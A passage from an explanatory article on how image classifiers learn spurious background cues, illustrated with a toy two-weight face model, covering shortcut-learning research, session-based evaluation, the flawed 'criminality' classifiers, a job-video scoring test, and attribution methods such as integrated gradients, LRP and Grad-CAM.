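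Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference for simple rules to the number of weight settings that implement them. Far more of a network's possible settings implement simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to reach a simple one. But simplicity doesn't fully explain why training favours the background. In the two-weight model, the face rule and the wall rule are equally simple, and the wall still dominates because it is stronger.

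### What a few counterexamples change

If one of Anna's eight training photographs had shown the beige wall, its features would be (1, −3) and its margin *u* − 3*v*. For both this margin and the usual *u* + 3*v* to be at least 1, *u* must be at least 1. The smallest weights therefore become (1, 0), so this one counterexample is enough to reduce the wall's weight to zero.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) started from almost the same example and found two reasons why real models still rely on the background when their training data include counterexamples.

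**Geometric skew** means that fitting a few counterexamples takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole data set with the proper features. The model can then keep its weights small by using the background for most images and handling the exceptions separately. For example, Anna's odd photograph could contain a speck of dust that appears in no other picture, which would give the model a third feature of strength 3.

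| Training photographs | Smallest weights (face, wall, speck) | Face's share of the score on a matching picture | Wall's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 matching | (0.10, 0.30, –) | 10% | 90% |
| 15 matching, 1 counterexample | (1, 0, –) | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with a speck on the counterexample | (0.36, 0.21, 0.43) | 36% | 64% |

In the last row, the speck outweighs the wall in the one picture where the wall is misleading. The model labels every training photograph correctly but would mistake Anna for Ben if she stood in front of any other beige wall. The counterexample still helped, raising the face's share from 10 to 36 percent.

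A classifier trained on real images can memorise a few exceptions from the detailed features of the object itself, without using a speck. Nagarajan and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits, training classifiers to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They attached to each image an extra number that imitated a background colour. They varied how often this number matched the label in training, from half the time to always, and reversed the relation in testing. The test accuracy of the smallest-weight classifier fell steadily as the number matched the label more often in training.

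They also proved bounds on the weight of the background feature. The size of a set of weights here is the square root of the sum of their squares. Let *r* be the size needed to fit just the counterexamples with the proper features, divided by the size needed to fit all images with those features. If the background has strength 1, its weight is between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1. With few counterexamples, *r* might be 0.01, and the weight is then at least 0.8. As counterexamples become as common as matching images, *r* approaches 1 and the weight must approach zero.

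Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found the same kind of memorisation in a linear model with 300 inputs. One input gave the label perfectly, another was a shortcut ten times as strong that matched the label 90 percent of the time, and the rest were noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, using the noise to memorise the hundred or so in which the shortcut didn't match the label. Its accuracy was below 40 percent on new data in which the shortcut matched only 10 percent of the time. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so the problem isn't limited to oversized networks.

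**Statistical skew** comes from unequal numbers of matching photographs and counterexamples, combined with limited training time. With fifteen matching photographs and one counterexample, the first training step from zero is proportional to (1, 2.6), barely different from (1, 3). Even with no speck to memorise, the weights approach (1, 0) very slowly. Under the exponential loss e^−*m*, which Nagarajan and colleagues analysed, the wall's contribution to the score soon settles at about 1.35, while the face's contribution keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time. Training until the face contributes ten times as much as the wall takes about 50,000 times as long as training until it contributes twice as much.

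In this small model, the face starts to influence the output more than the wall does early in training, so the model soon labels the counterexample correctly. The wall still has some influence, which matters when the face signal is weak, for instance because Anna has half turned away.

To isolate this effect in networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built datasets with a statistical skew but no geometric one. They made two copies of each image, one with a matching cue and one with a contradictory cue, and duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new shapes or details, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the unequal set still made more errors when the cue changed, both on digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects.

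The duplication test is relevant to face photography because pictures from the same session are often near-duplicates. If most of Anna's pictures come from one session, these near-duplicates can make a model rely more heavily on that session's wall, even though taking more pictures in a session does not make a coincidence between wall and person more likely.

### When the shortcut takes hold

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses how a network with one hidden layer comes to rely on a shortcut during training. The task's true rule is harder than the shortcut because the label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither is informative alone. The shortcut is a third input that directly matches the label in most examples.

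They proved that the model learns the shortcut first. In the early phase, the weights for both rules grow at similar exponential rates, but the shortcut has a large head start because it is useful on its own. In the later phase, the shortcut already gives most training examples a large enough margin that they produce almost no further change in the weights, so the true rule stops developing. In the two-weight model, the factor 1/(1 + e^*m*) slows learning of the face in the same way, because it shrinks once the wall has supplied the margin.

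If counterexamples are rare enough, the network's accuracy on them tends to zero as the number of inputs grows, even with enough data to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. In simulations with more counterexamples, some hidden units learned the true rule later in training, but others still encoded the shortcut. A network that labels counterexamples correctly may therefore still contain a working wall detector.

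*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves, for a simplified model of network training, that a shortcut is learned faster than the core feature if it is strong enough and matches the label often enough. The two-weight model has a similar condition. If a share *p* of the photographs match, the first step changes the wall's weight by 3(2*p* − 1) for every 1 it adds to the face's, so the wall's weight grows faster at first if more than two thirds of the photographs match.

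Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, directly observed the order in which a network learned features from coloured handwritten digits. The network learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches (fewer images per training step) weakened the reliance on colour. Their theoretical explanation assumes that the network already contains separate parts for colour and digit, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the theory. If face classifiers learn in the same order, stopping training early, a common guard against overfitting, could leave a model relying mostly on the background.

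Li and colleagues found that adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour. Hermann and colleagues found that noise weakened the reliance on backgrounds, but they added it only to the background. Noise over a whole portrait probably obscures the fine differences between two faces more than it obscures the average colour of a wall, so it could make a classifier rely more on the background.

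### How people differ

People don't pick up cues the way networks do. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught five categories of unfamiliar figures to people and to convolutional neural networks, then the standard type of image network. Each figure consisted of coloured patches arranged in segments. Either its overall shape or a second cue was enough to identify the category. The second cue could be, for example, the colour of one segment or a single patch at a particular place. Twenty-five people took part in each version of the experiment.

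When both cues were perfectly predictive, the networks relied more on the second cue, while people relied on shape. People scored between 20 and 24 percent on figures that had the second cue but no coherent shape, where guessing would give 20 percent. Malhotra and colleagues then removed the shape from a fifth of the training figures, so that the second cue was more predictive than shape. The networks now relied on the second cue almost exclusively, but people still ignored it.

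Further tests suggest that people could not use some of these cues even when they tried. In one test, no figure had a meaningful shape, so people could learn the categories only from the other cue. The networks learned all the cues, but people scored at chance when the cue was the colour of one segment or a single patch, and telling a new group exactly what to look for did not help.

The exception was when the second cue was the colour of the whole figure. Then 13 of the 25 people used colour instead of shape, and 18 did so when colour was the more predictive cue. Anna's blue wall is more like this cue than like a single patch, so a person sorting the photographs might well notice it. The difference between people and networks is likely to matter more for small or faint cues, such as the corner of a lampshade or a camera's noise pattern. A developer who sees nothing suspicious in the pictures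 can't rule those out.

The experiment shows that networks use local cues that people overlook. This is a narrower claim than the older one that networks recognise objects by texture instead of shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested people and networks on images from which they had removed shape, texture or colour cues. They found that convolutional networks have no built-in texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. Such a network could still learn to recognise Anna by her wall if that is the easiest cue available, but it would not necessarily ignore the shapes in her face.

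### Small training sets and pretrained models

With only sixteen photographs, most developers would start with a network already trained on millions of images, and either adjust it slightly or train only a new final layer. If they train only the final layer, the two-weight model applies quite directly, because that layer is linear and the pretrained network determines the strength of each feature. If the pretrained network had learned to recognise faces and ignore their surroundings, the strengths might be 3 for the face and 1 for the wall. The face would then supply 90 percent of the score after training on the same sixteen photographs.

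General-purpose pretraining offers less protection. Hermann and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer. Pretraining helped, but the classifier still relied more on the background when the background was larger or clearer. Malhotra and colleagues used a network whose pretraining was designed to encourage reliance on shape, and froze 49 of its 50 layers. When another cue was more predictive than shape in the new task, the classifier still relied on that cue.

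*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) includes tests of four large pretrained models with only one training image per class. One test uses Spawrious, a set of pictures of four dog breeds in which each breed's background changes between training and testing. With one randomly chosen image per breed, accuracy varied widely between models, from 68 percent for DINO-v2 to 46 percent for CLIP, 33 percent for EVA-02 and 32 percent for MoCo-v3. Guessing would give 25 percent. These figures do not isolate the background's effect, since one picture may also be too little to learn what a breed looks like.

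The same paper reports four accuracies between 57 and 72 percent for single random images from Waterbirds. A classifier that always answered "landbird" would have beaten all four, because about 78 percent of the standard Waterbirds test pictures show landbirds.

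## What goes wrong on new photographs

Training gave the two-weight model a weight of 0.1 for the face and 0.3 for the wall. If Anna is photographed in front of Ben's beige wall, her face still adds 0.1 to the score, but the wall adds −0.9 instead of 0.9. The score is −0.8, so the model labels her Ben. In front of a neutral wall, whose background feature is 0, her score is 0.1, all of it from her face. The model labels her correctly, but the margin is a tenth of what it was in training.

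The model can mistake Anna for Ben even when the new wall is much less beige than his. If the wall's background feature is *b*, Anna's score is 0.1 + 0.3*b*, which turns negative once *b* drops below −1/3, one ninth of the way from neutral to Ben's beige. An empty blue wall scores 0.9 for "Anna", nine times Anna's own score in front of a neutral wall.

### Accuracy depends on the new backgrounds

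Call a background mismatched if it points to the wrong person, and let *q* be the share of new photographs with a mismatched background. If all the others match, then

accuracy = (1 − *q*) × accuracy on matching backgrounds + *q* × accuracy on mismatched backgrounds

The two-weight model is right on 100 percent of matching pictures and 0 percent of mismatched ones, because all photographs of a person have the same face feature. Real faces and walls vary from picture to picture, so suppose instead that a classifier is right on 98 percent of matching pictures and 20 percent of mismatched ones.

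| Share of mismatches, *q* | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 78.5% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 1 | 20% |

A random split of Anna's and Ben's twenty photographs gives a held-out set with *q* = 0, where *q* is the share of photographs whose background misleads the classifier. Testing on that set measures the 98 percent accuracy on photographs with helpful backgrounds, but not the 20 percent accuracy on those with misleading ones. Once *q* passes about 0.62, the classifier does worse than a coin toss.

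One accuracy figure from a new place isn't enough to diagnose the problem either. A classifier that ignores walls but is poor at faces could score 59 percent on every background, and at *q* = 0.5 it would have the same accuracy as the classifier in the table. To tell the two apart, a developer has to measure accuracy on matching and mismatched pictures separately.

Average accuracy can also hide whose pictures the classifier gets wrong. Suppose Anna and Ben move to an office where every wall is beige. Anna's pictures, which are half of the total, are then all mismatched. The classifier correctly identifies 98 percent of Ben's pictures and 20 percent of Anna's, for an average of 59 percent.

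The formula is simplified: it leaves out neutral walls, which would need a third term, and lighting. A new room usually changes both the wall and the light on the face, and the change in light can lower accuracy even where the background matches.

### Why the errors repeat, often with confidence

Errors caused by the wall aren't independent across pictures from one session, because the pictures share the same wall. A majority vote over five pictures of the same person therefore helps less than it would if errors were independent, in which case a 20 percent error rate would fall to about 6 percent. Voting can even lower accuracy. If the classifier is right on only 20 percent of mismatched pictures, a vote over five of them is right about 6 percent of the time, even if its correct answers are independent.

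A second classifier may not help much, because different models often fail on the same backgrounds. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of object, such as cars and cats, onto eight kinds of background. Li used twenty classifiers trained on ImageNet to find the hardest pairing, which is the one-to-one matching of object kinds to background kinds with the lowest average accuracy. Li then tested other classifiers on new photographs, keeping the 14 whose accuracy hardly changed when objects were pasted back onto their original backgrounds. Those 14 averaged 50.3 percent accuracy on random pairings and 43.7 percent on the hardest one.

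Most of that drop came from airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea. When Li left out those two objects and two backgrounds, the remaining drop was too uncertain to show that the difficulty carries over from one classifier to another. So the classifiers share some strong associations, but not necessarily a general pattern of errors.

A classifier can also be confident when it is wrong. The loss in the two-weight model treats 1/(1 + e^−score) as the probability of "Anna". With weights of 0.1 and 0.3, the model gives Anna a probability of 73 percent when she stands in front of her own wall, and gives Ben 69 percent when she stands in front of his. Longer training makes the weights larger without changing their ratio. When they reach 1 and 3, both probabilities exceed 99.9 percent, but Anna gets only 73 percent when she stands in front of a neutral wall. A developer who discarded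 every answer below 90 percent would lose this correct label and keep the wrong one.

A drop in confidence can warn that the face and background conflict, but the size of the drop depends on how much each contributes to the score. If the face supplies a share *f* of the score on a matching picture, the score on a mismatched one is 2*f* − 1 times as large. For *f* = 0.1 the factor is −0.8, so the model gives the wrong answer with nearly as much confidence as it gave the right one. For *f* = 0.5 the factor is 0, and the model favors neither answer.

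In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied how the background affects confidence in three vision-language models, two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP. These models label a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions. The researchers measured confidence on the Waterbirds dataset as the gap between the two highest class scores. Swapping the background behind the same bird changed this gap, which tended to be larger when the bird and background matched.

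The models could then decline to answer when the gap was small, with a threshold meant to keep 80 percent of the pictures. Sorting the pictures by bird type and background gives four groups. In the group that the models answered least often, the share of pictures answered was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. Declining low-confidence pictures removed some difficult ones, but many errors remained. For OpenAI's version of CLIP, 28.1 percent of the accepted answers were wrong in the group with the most errors, compared with 22.7 percent under a reference rule that ignores the groups.

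Using the highest class score alone as the measure of confidence reduced the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, a collection of 60 kinds of object in six kinds of surroundings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Changing the confidence measure is therefore not a general remedy.

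### Splitting by session

Holding back whole sessions instead of random pictures can often reveal the problem before anyone uses the classifier.

Suppose Anna is photographed in three sessions, two against the blue wall and one against the beige wall, and Ben in three others, one against the blue wall and two against the beige. If the photographs are split at random into training and test sets, the classifier may still score close to 100 percent without learning either face, because it can recognise each session's mix of wall, light and camera settings.

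Now the developer holds back Anna's beige session and Ben's blue one. In the remaining pictures, the wall color perfectly separates the two people, and in the held-out pictures it always indicates the wrong person. With the accuracies assumed above, the classifier scores 20 percent. The gap between this and the random-split score is a sign that the classifier relies on the wall.

The result depends on which sessions the developer holds back. If the developer holds back one of Anna's blue sessions and one of Ben's beige ones, the training pictures contain one session of each colour for each person. Wall colour alone then can't predict who is in a picture, so the score is little guide to how the classifier would behave if wall colour matched the person more often. It is therefore better to hold back each session in turn and look at the worst result as well as the average.

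Session splitting cannot expose a cue that stays the same in all of a person's sessions. In the original twenty photographs Anna is always in front of the blue wall, so *q* is 0 however the developer divides them. The developer needs at least one session in another room. Even then, a drop in accuracy shows only that some difference between the sessions mattered, because hair and clothes may have changed along with the room, as they did in the albums Oh and colleagues used.

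A larger benchmark can have the same weakness as a random split. Models with higher accuracy on the original test set are commonly found to do better on shifted test sets too. Salaudeen and colleagues, cited by Li, argue that this pattern appears when spurious features stay associated with the labels in every part of the benchmark, and that it should not hold if the association is reversed. A good score on a second test set is therefore reassuring only if the suspected cue no longer predicts the label there.

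### The "criminality" classifiers

Bowyer and colleagues showed how much difference a truly separate test can make. Hashemi and Hall's 97 percent accuracy at telling "criminals" from "non-criminals" depended on taking the two classes from separate sources. They used 5,000 pictures of each class, all cropped to the face, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels and in greyscale.

This preparation makes the two classes look more alike to a person, but many differences remain, including those in printing, camera and file format. The mugshots had always been grey, while the other pictures were converted from colour, and the conversion itself could have left a trace. Hashemi and Hall acknowledged that camera, lighting, background and resolution differed, but thought these differences might have helped the classifier only slightly. They and the journal later agreed to retract the paper.

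The classes also differed in the faces themselves. About 96 percent of the "criminal" pictures showed men, compared with 75 percent of the others. Labeling every man a criminal and every woman a non-criminal would have been right 61 percent of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues found a similar weakness in a study by Wu and Zhang, which reported 89.5 percent accuracy. Its 730 "criminal" identity photographs came from Chinese police authorities, and its 1,126 "non-criminal" ones came from the web. Any consistent difference between the two sources would have predicted the label.

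To test the explanation, Bowyer and colleagues built their own classifier. They labelled 1,721 frontal pictures from the NIST mugshots "criminal" and 1,721 from LFW, the collection of everyday photographs of people, "non-criminal". They described each picture by the directions of the edges in small patches and trained a support vector machine, a standard simple classifier, on a random 60 percent of the pictures. It classified 95.86 percent of the rest correctly.

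They then ran the same classifier on 689 frontal pictures from FERET, a research collection whose subjects they assumed had few or no criminal convictions. It labelled 63 percent of them criminal. On the earlier held-out set, it had labelled at most about 8 percent of the "non-criminal" pictures criminal, a bound that assumes all its errors were of this kind. The random split had not revealed the problem because the held-out pictures came from the same two collections as the training pictures.

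All the pictures in the FERET test should have received the same label, so the test measures false alarms but not whether the classifier would recognise mugshots from another police force. Testing that would need a second collection of mugshots. The 63 percent result is still enough to show that the 95.86 percent result gives no information about criminality.

The cue in this experiment is the picture's source, which includes more than the background. Mugshots usually have a plain backdrop and news photographs a cluttered one, so edges around the head may have helped distinguish them. Printing, scanning, focus and file compression also affect edges, including those on the face. FERET portraits may have looked more like mugshots than like news photographs in several of these ways, so replacing the backdrop alone would not necessarily have corrected the labels.

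Splitting the data by source could not have fixed the study by Hashemi and Hall, because all of its "criminal" pictures came from one mugshot collection. Holding that collection back for testing would have left none for training. Bowyer and colleagues therefore propose that journals reject any study of this kind in which the pictures for each label come from a different source. They suggest that a more convincing study would compare people cropped from the same group photograph, one with a criminal record and one without.

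They also argue that no design could make the task work, because planning a crime, committing it or being convicted of it does not change a face in any distinctive way. Anna and Ben's faces do distinguish them, so a classifier that stopped using the walls in their photographs could still learn to tell them apart.

### A bookshelf in a job interview

In 2021 journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, tested commercial software that assesses job applicants from video. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes the maker only as a Munich start-up, but Drage and Mackereth identify it as Retorio in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022). The software scores applicants on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

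Journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk produced several hundred clips, changing one factor at a time. In one part, an actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits. In the other, video producers digitally altered recordings of a varied group of people. The software attributed completely different traits to the same person depending on the background.

The best-known example appears in Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*. One test subject scored much higher on conscientiousness and significantly lower on neuroticism with a bookshelf or art behind him than with a plain background. Darkening a video of a Black woman lowered her agreeableness score and raised her neuroticism score. Changes to the sound had little effect.

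This background swap test keeps the person the same, so it is good evidence that the scores depended on the background. The published accounts are less clear about how large the effect was across all the people tested. Digital editing can also leave traces around a person's outline, so the best comparison would be with a plain background inserted in the same way.

Retorio replied that, as in a normal job interview, "these factors are taken into account for the assessment". Inverse places the reply after the results for glasses and clothing, so Retorio may not have been defending the bookshelf effect specifically. On its website, Retorio says it ensures its results include only factors within the applicant's control. An applicant can usually choose a background, so a bookshelf might meet this rule even though it is poor evidence of personality.

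The software could have learned the bookshelf cue in two ways. Perhaps the people with bookshelves in the training videos happened to be older or better prepared, and the raters gave them high scores for those reasons. Or the bookshelves themselves may have influenced the raters, in which case the software copied a human judgement.

A model trained on human ratings can copy the raters' biases. Retorio describes a data set of more than 12,000 people, whose personalities more than 2,500 assessors rated from short video clips. By 90 percent accuracy, the company means that its estimates differ from the human ratings by 10 percent on average. If people rate someone in front of books as more conscientious, a model that does the same becomes more accurate by this measure.

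Retorio checked the ratings for systematic bias by comparing average scores between groups, such as ethnic groups, and adjusting them where they differed because of group membership. It does not describe a similar adjustment for backgrounds.

Experiments with human raters give the copying explanation some support. In *Virtual first impressions*, Cook, Thompson and Ross (2023) showed 167 people faces on six backgrounds and asked how trustworthy and competent each person seemed. Faces in front of bookcases or plants scored highly on both, but the differences were small. On a seven-point scale, trustworthiness averaged 4.63 with a bookcase, 4.49 with a blank wall and 4.38 with a living room. The study used still photographs and did not ask about conscientiousness or neuroticism. It also cites an earlier study of video interviews in which the background did not affect ratings of the five traits.

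It is therefore plausible but unproven that the software copied a human preference, and a small preference may not explain a large change in its scores. A direct test would be to show human raters the broadcaster's clips with and without the bookshelf. If their ratings shifted as much as the software's scores, copying would be the better explanation. If their ratings hardly shifted, a coincidence in the training videos would be more likely.

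Testing on held-out sessions could reveal a coincidental cue, because the coincidence might not recur in them. It would not reveal a cue copied from the raters, since raters who favour bookshelves do so in every session. Whether a copied cue counts as spurious depends on the classifier's intended use. The cue helps to predict what raters will think of an applicant, but it would mislead an employer who wants to know how carefully the applicant works.

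### Measured effects in general image classifiers

Researchers have measured background effects more thoroughly for objects than for faces, because they can paste one object onto many backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, the test that later work most often reuses, which has nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. One version of the test pastes each object onto a background from another picture of its own class, and a second uses a background from a randomly chosen class. Because both versions involve pasting, the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of a misleading background fairly well.

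The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for models trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for models trained only on the nine classes. A randomly chosen class is the right one about one time in nine, so *q* is about 8/9. By the mismatch formula, the second group's accuracy was therefore about 15 to 25 points lower on mismatched backgrounds than on matching ones.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5 percent of the objects, they found one that led a model to name the background's class instead. That rate is much higher than the average effect because it comes from a deliberate search. Models also needed the original background to classify about 35 percent of the original pictures correctly.

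A model can be highly accurate without relying mainly on the object. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added noise to either the object or the background in pictures that every model classified with over 90 percent accuracy. Noise on the object lowered accuracy more on average, but for ships and birds, background noise often lowered it more. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to mislead the model, made one family of networks relatively more sensitive to the background.

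Newer models still lose accuracy on ImageNet-9. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares a new way of training vision-language models with two established ones, InfoNCE and SigLIP, by training a simple classifier on each model's fixed features. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, relative to the original pictures.

| Training method | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Difference |
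|---|---|---|---|
| LeVLJEPA | 5.95 | 17.21 | 11.26 |
| InfoNCE | 6.57 | 18.67 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 7.03 | 18.09 | 11.06 |

*LeVLJEPA* emphasises that its own method loses the least in both tests. The three methods differ little in the last column, which corresponds to the measure used by Xiao and colleagues. All three fall within the range for ImageNet-trained models in 2020, although the comparison is rough because the models were trained differently.

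*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) graded how well objects matched their backgrounds, rather than sorting them into matching and mismatched. The researchers erased the object from a photograph, pasted in another, and measured how different the two objects were using the internal class descriptions of ten trained classifiers. In all 35 models they tested, including CLIP, accuracy fell as the difference grew, by 9 to 19 points between the most similar and the most different pairs. The result depends on the measure used, since distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave a different curve.

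Six representative models identified the object correctly 13.3 percent of the time on average when it had been erased and only the background remained. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 percent of the time. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right class, so a background can suggest a range of likely objects without identifying one.

Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one model that divides a picture into patches and combines the information from them. In some of the model's errors, many patches still indicated the correct object. A method that made more use of the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop it. A face classifier could fail in a similar way: it could compute enough about Anna's face to recognise her but still give the wall more weight in its answer.

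Accuracy in new surroundings can fall much more for some classes than for others. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested a version of CLIP on 33,000 synthetic pictures of objects in 20 kinds of surroundings. Accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower than on the original ImageNet pictures, but some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. An image-editing model produced the synthetic pictures, so changes to the objects themselves may explain part of the loss.

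Backgrounds also affect models that answer questions about pictures, but removing the background does not always improve recognition. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that masking the background raised the share of objects LLaVA recognised from 62 to 71 percent, but lowered InternVL's share from 91 to 76 percent.

*ORIC* (2025) tested GPT-5 and three other models on questions about which objects a picture contains. They scored between 96 and 100 on ordinary questions, measured by F1, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. They scored about 60 on questions about the same pictures where the object and scene did not fit together. A person had picked those questions, so the drop shows a weakness in unusual cases rather than a typical error rate.

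*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models, the best of which answered only 37.1 percent of the questions correctly. That score calls for caution because the paper started from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and kept those where a spurious cue seemed to be the reason. The questions also covered 124 types of cue, not all of them backgrounds.

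## How attribution methods show what a classifier used

An attribution method needs only the classifier and one photograph to produce an attribution map, whereas a background swap needs edited pictures and a session split needs photographs from a second room. Attribution methods use different definitions of a pixel's contribution to the output, so they can produce different maps from the same classifier and photograph.

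The two-weight model is small enough that we can apply most of the methods by hand. Its score for "Anna" is 0.1 × face + 0.3 × background. In the photograph of Anna in front of the blue wall, the face feature is 1 and the background feature is 3, so the score is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.

### Gradients

Gradient saliency measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from linear models, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one picture a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the score *S* with respect to the pixel values:

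*w*ᵢ = ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

A program computes *S* in a forward pass through the network and then all the derivatives in a single backward pass. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three.

For Anna's photograph, the derivatives are the model's weights, 0.1 for the face and 0.3 for the wall. They are the same for any other photograph, including one of Ben, because the model is linear.

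Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, *x*ᵢ × ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, and keeps the sign. It estimates how much each feature contributes to the score of this picture. The face gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the wall gets 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

Both methods fail when a score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 its gradient is 0, so both methods give *x* no credit, although *x* is the only reason the function isn't 0.

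Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures what each feature contributes to the difference between the picture's score and the score of a baseline, which is a reference picture meant to contain no information, often a plain black one. The program blends the baseline *x*′ into the picture *x* in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, and averages:

attributionᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × average of ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ on the straight line from *x*′ to *x*

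In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the whole rise. The attributions always add up to the picture's score minus the baseline's, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of that difference, and they advise developers to check that the two are close.

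The gradient is the same at every step from a baseline with both features at zero to Anna's photograph. Integrated gradients therefore gives 0.1 and 0.9, the same values as gradient times input.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself among the pixels. It starts with the whole score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time, giving each unit a portion in proportion to what that unit contributed. If unit *i* contributed *z*ᵢⱼ to unit *j*, and *j* holds the relevance *R*ⱼ, then *i* receives

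*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

and adds up what it receives from all such units. Each layer passes on everything it gets, so the relevances of the pixels sum to the score. This is LRP's conservation rule.

Suppose a network computes Anna's score with two hidden units. Unit A computes 0.1 × face + 0.1 × background, which gives 0.4. Unit B computes 0.2 × background, which gives 0.6. The output adds the two to get 1.0. LRP passes 0.4 of the score back to A and 0.6 to B. The face contributed 0.1 of A's 0.4 and the background contributed 0.3, while all of B's 0.6 came from the background. LRP therefore assigns 0.1 to the face and 0.9 to the background.

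The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so LRP has variants for different layers. The ε rule adds a small number to the denominator. The αβ rule shares out the positive contributions *z*⁺ and the negative ones *z*⁻ separately:

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (α *z*⁺ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *z*⁺ᵢⱼ + β *z*⁻ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *z*⁻ᵢⱼ) × *R*ⱼ, with α + β = 1

*Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues, 2017) applied LRP to photographs of faces. It used the ε rule in the layers nearest the output and the αβ rule with β = −1 in the convolutional layers below, then added the relevances of the three colour channels for each pixel. A positive value means the pixel supports the label, and a negative value means it counts against it. Other rules will give a somewhat different map for the same network.

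### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM shows roughly where in a picture a network found the patterns that raise the score for a label. It works on a late layer of a convolutional network instead of on pixels. Such a layer holds a stack of feature maps, which are small grids *A*ᵏ that each record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient of the score over the *Z* cells of each feature map, which gives the map a single weight:

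αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

They then add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative results to zero:

*L* = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ᵏ)

Enlarged to the size of the picture, *L* becomes the familiar blurry heatmap.

The two-weight model has no feature maps, so applying Grad-CAM to it requires assuming some. Suppose the grid has two cells, one for Anna's face and one for the wall. One network has a feature map that responds only to faces, with values (1, 0), and another that responds only to walls, with values (0, 3). If it weights these maps by 0.1 and 0.3 in every cell, Grad-CAM gives 0.1 for the face and 0.9 for the wall. A second network computes the same score from the same photograph, but has a single feature map with values (1, 3). Grad-CAM then averages the gradients of the two cells, 0.1 and 0.3, to get 0.2, and gives 0.2 for the face and 0.6 for the wall.

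### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion is the most direct method, since it hides part of the picture and records how far the score falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to check whether a classifier locates the object or merely relies on its surroundings, which is exactly the question about Anna's wall. A program slides a grey square across the picture, runs the classifier at every position, and plots the result. The attribution of a patch is

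*S*(picture) − *S*(picture with the patch hidden)

If hiding a feature sets it to zero, hiding the wall lowers Anna's score from 1 to 0.1, while hiding the face lowers it only to 0.9. Each feature's attribution is the drop in score, so the wall gets 0.9 and the face gets 0.1.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many parts at once in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, split the picture into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, hide a random selection of them behind grey, and run the classifier on the result. After many repetitions, they fit a linear model *g* that predicts the classifier's output *f* from which segments are visible. The fit minimises

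Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

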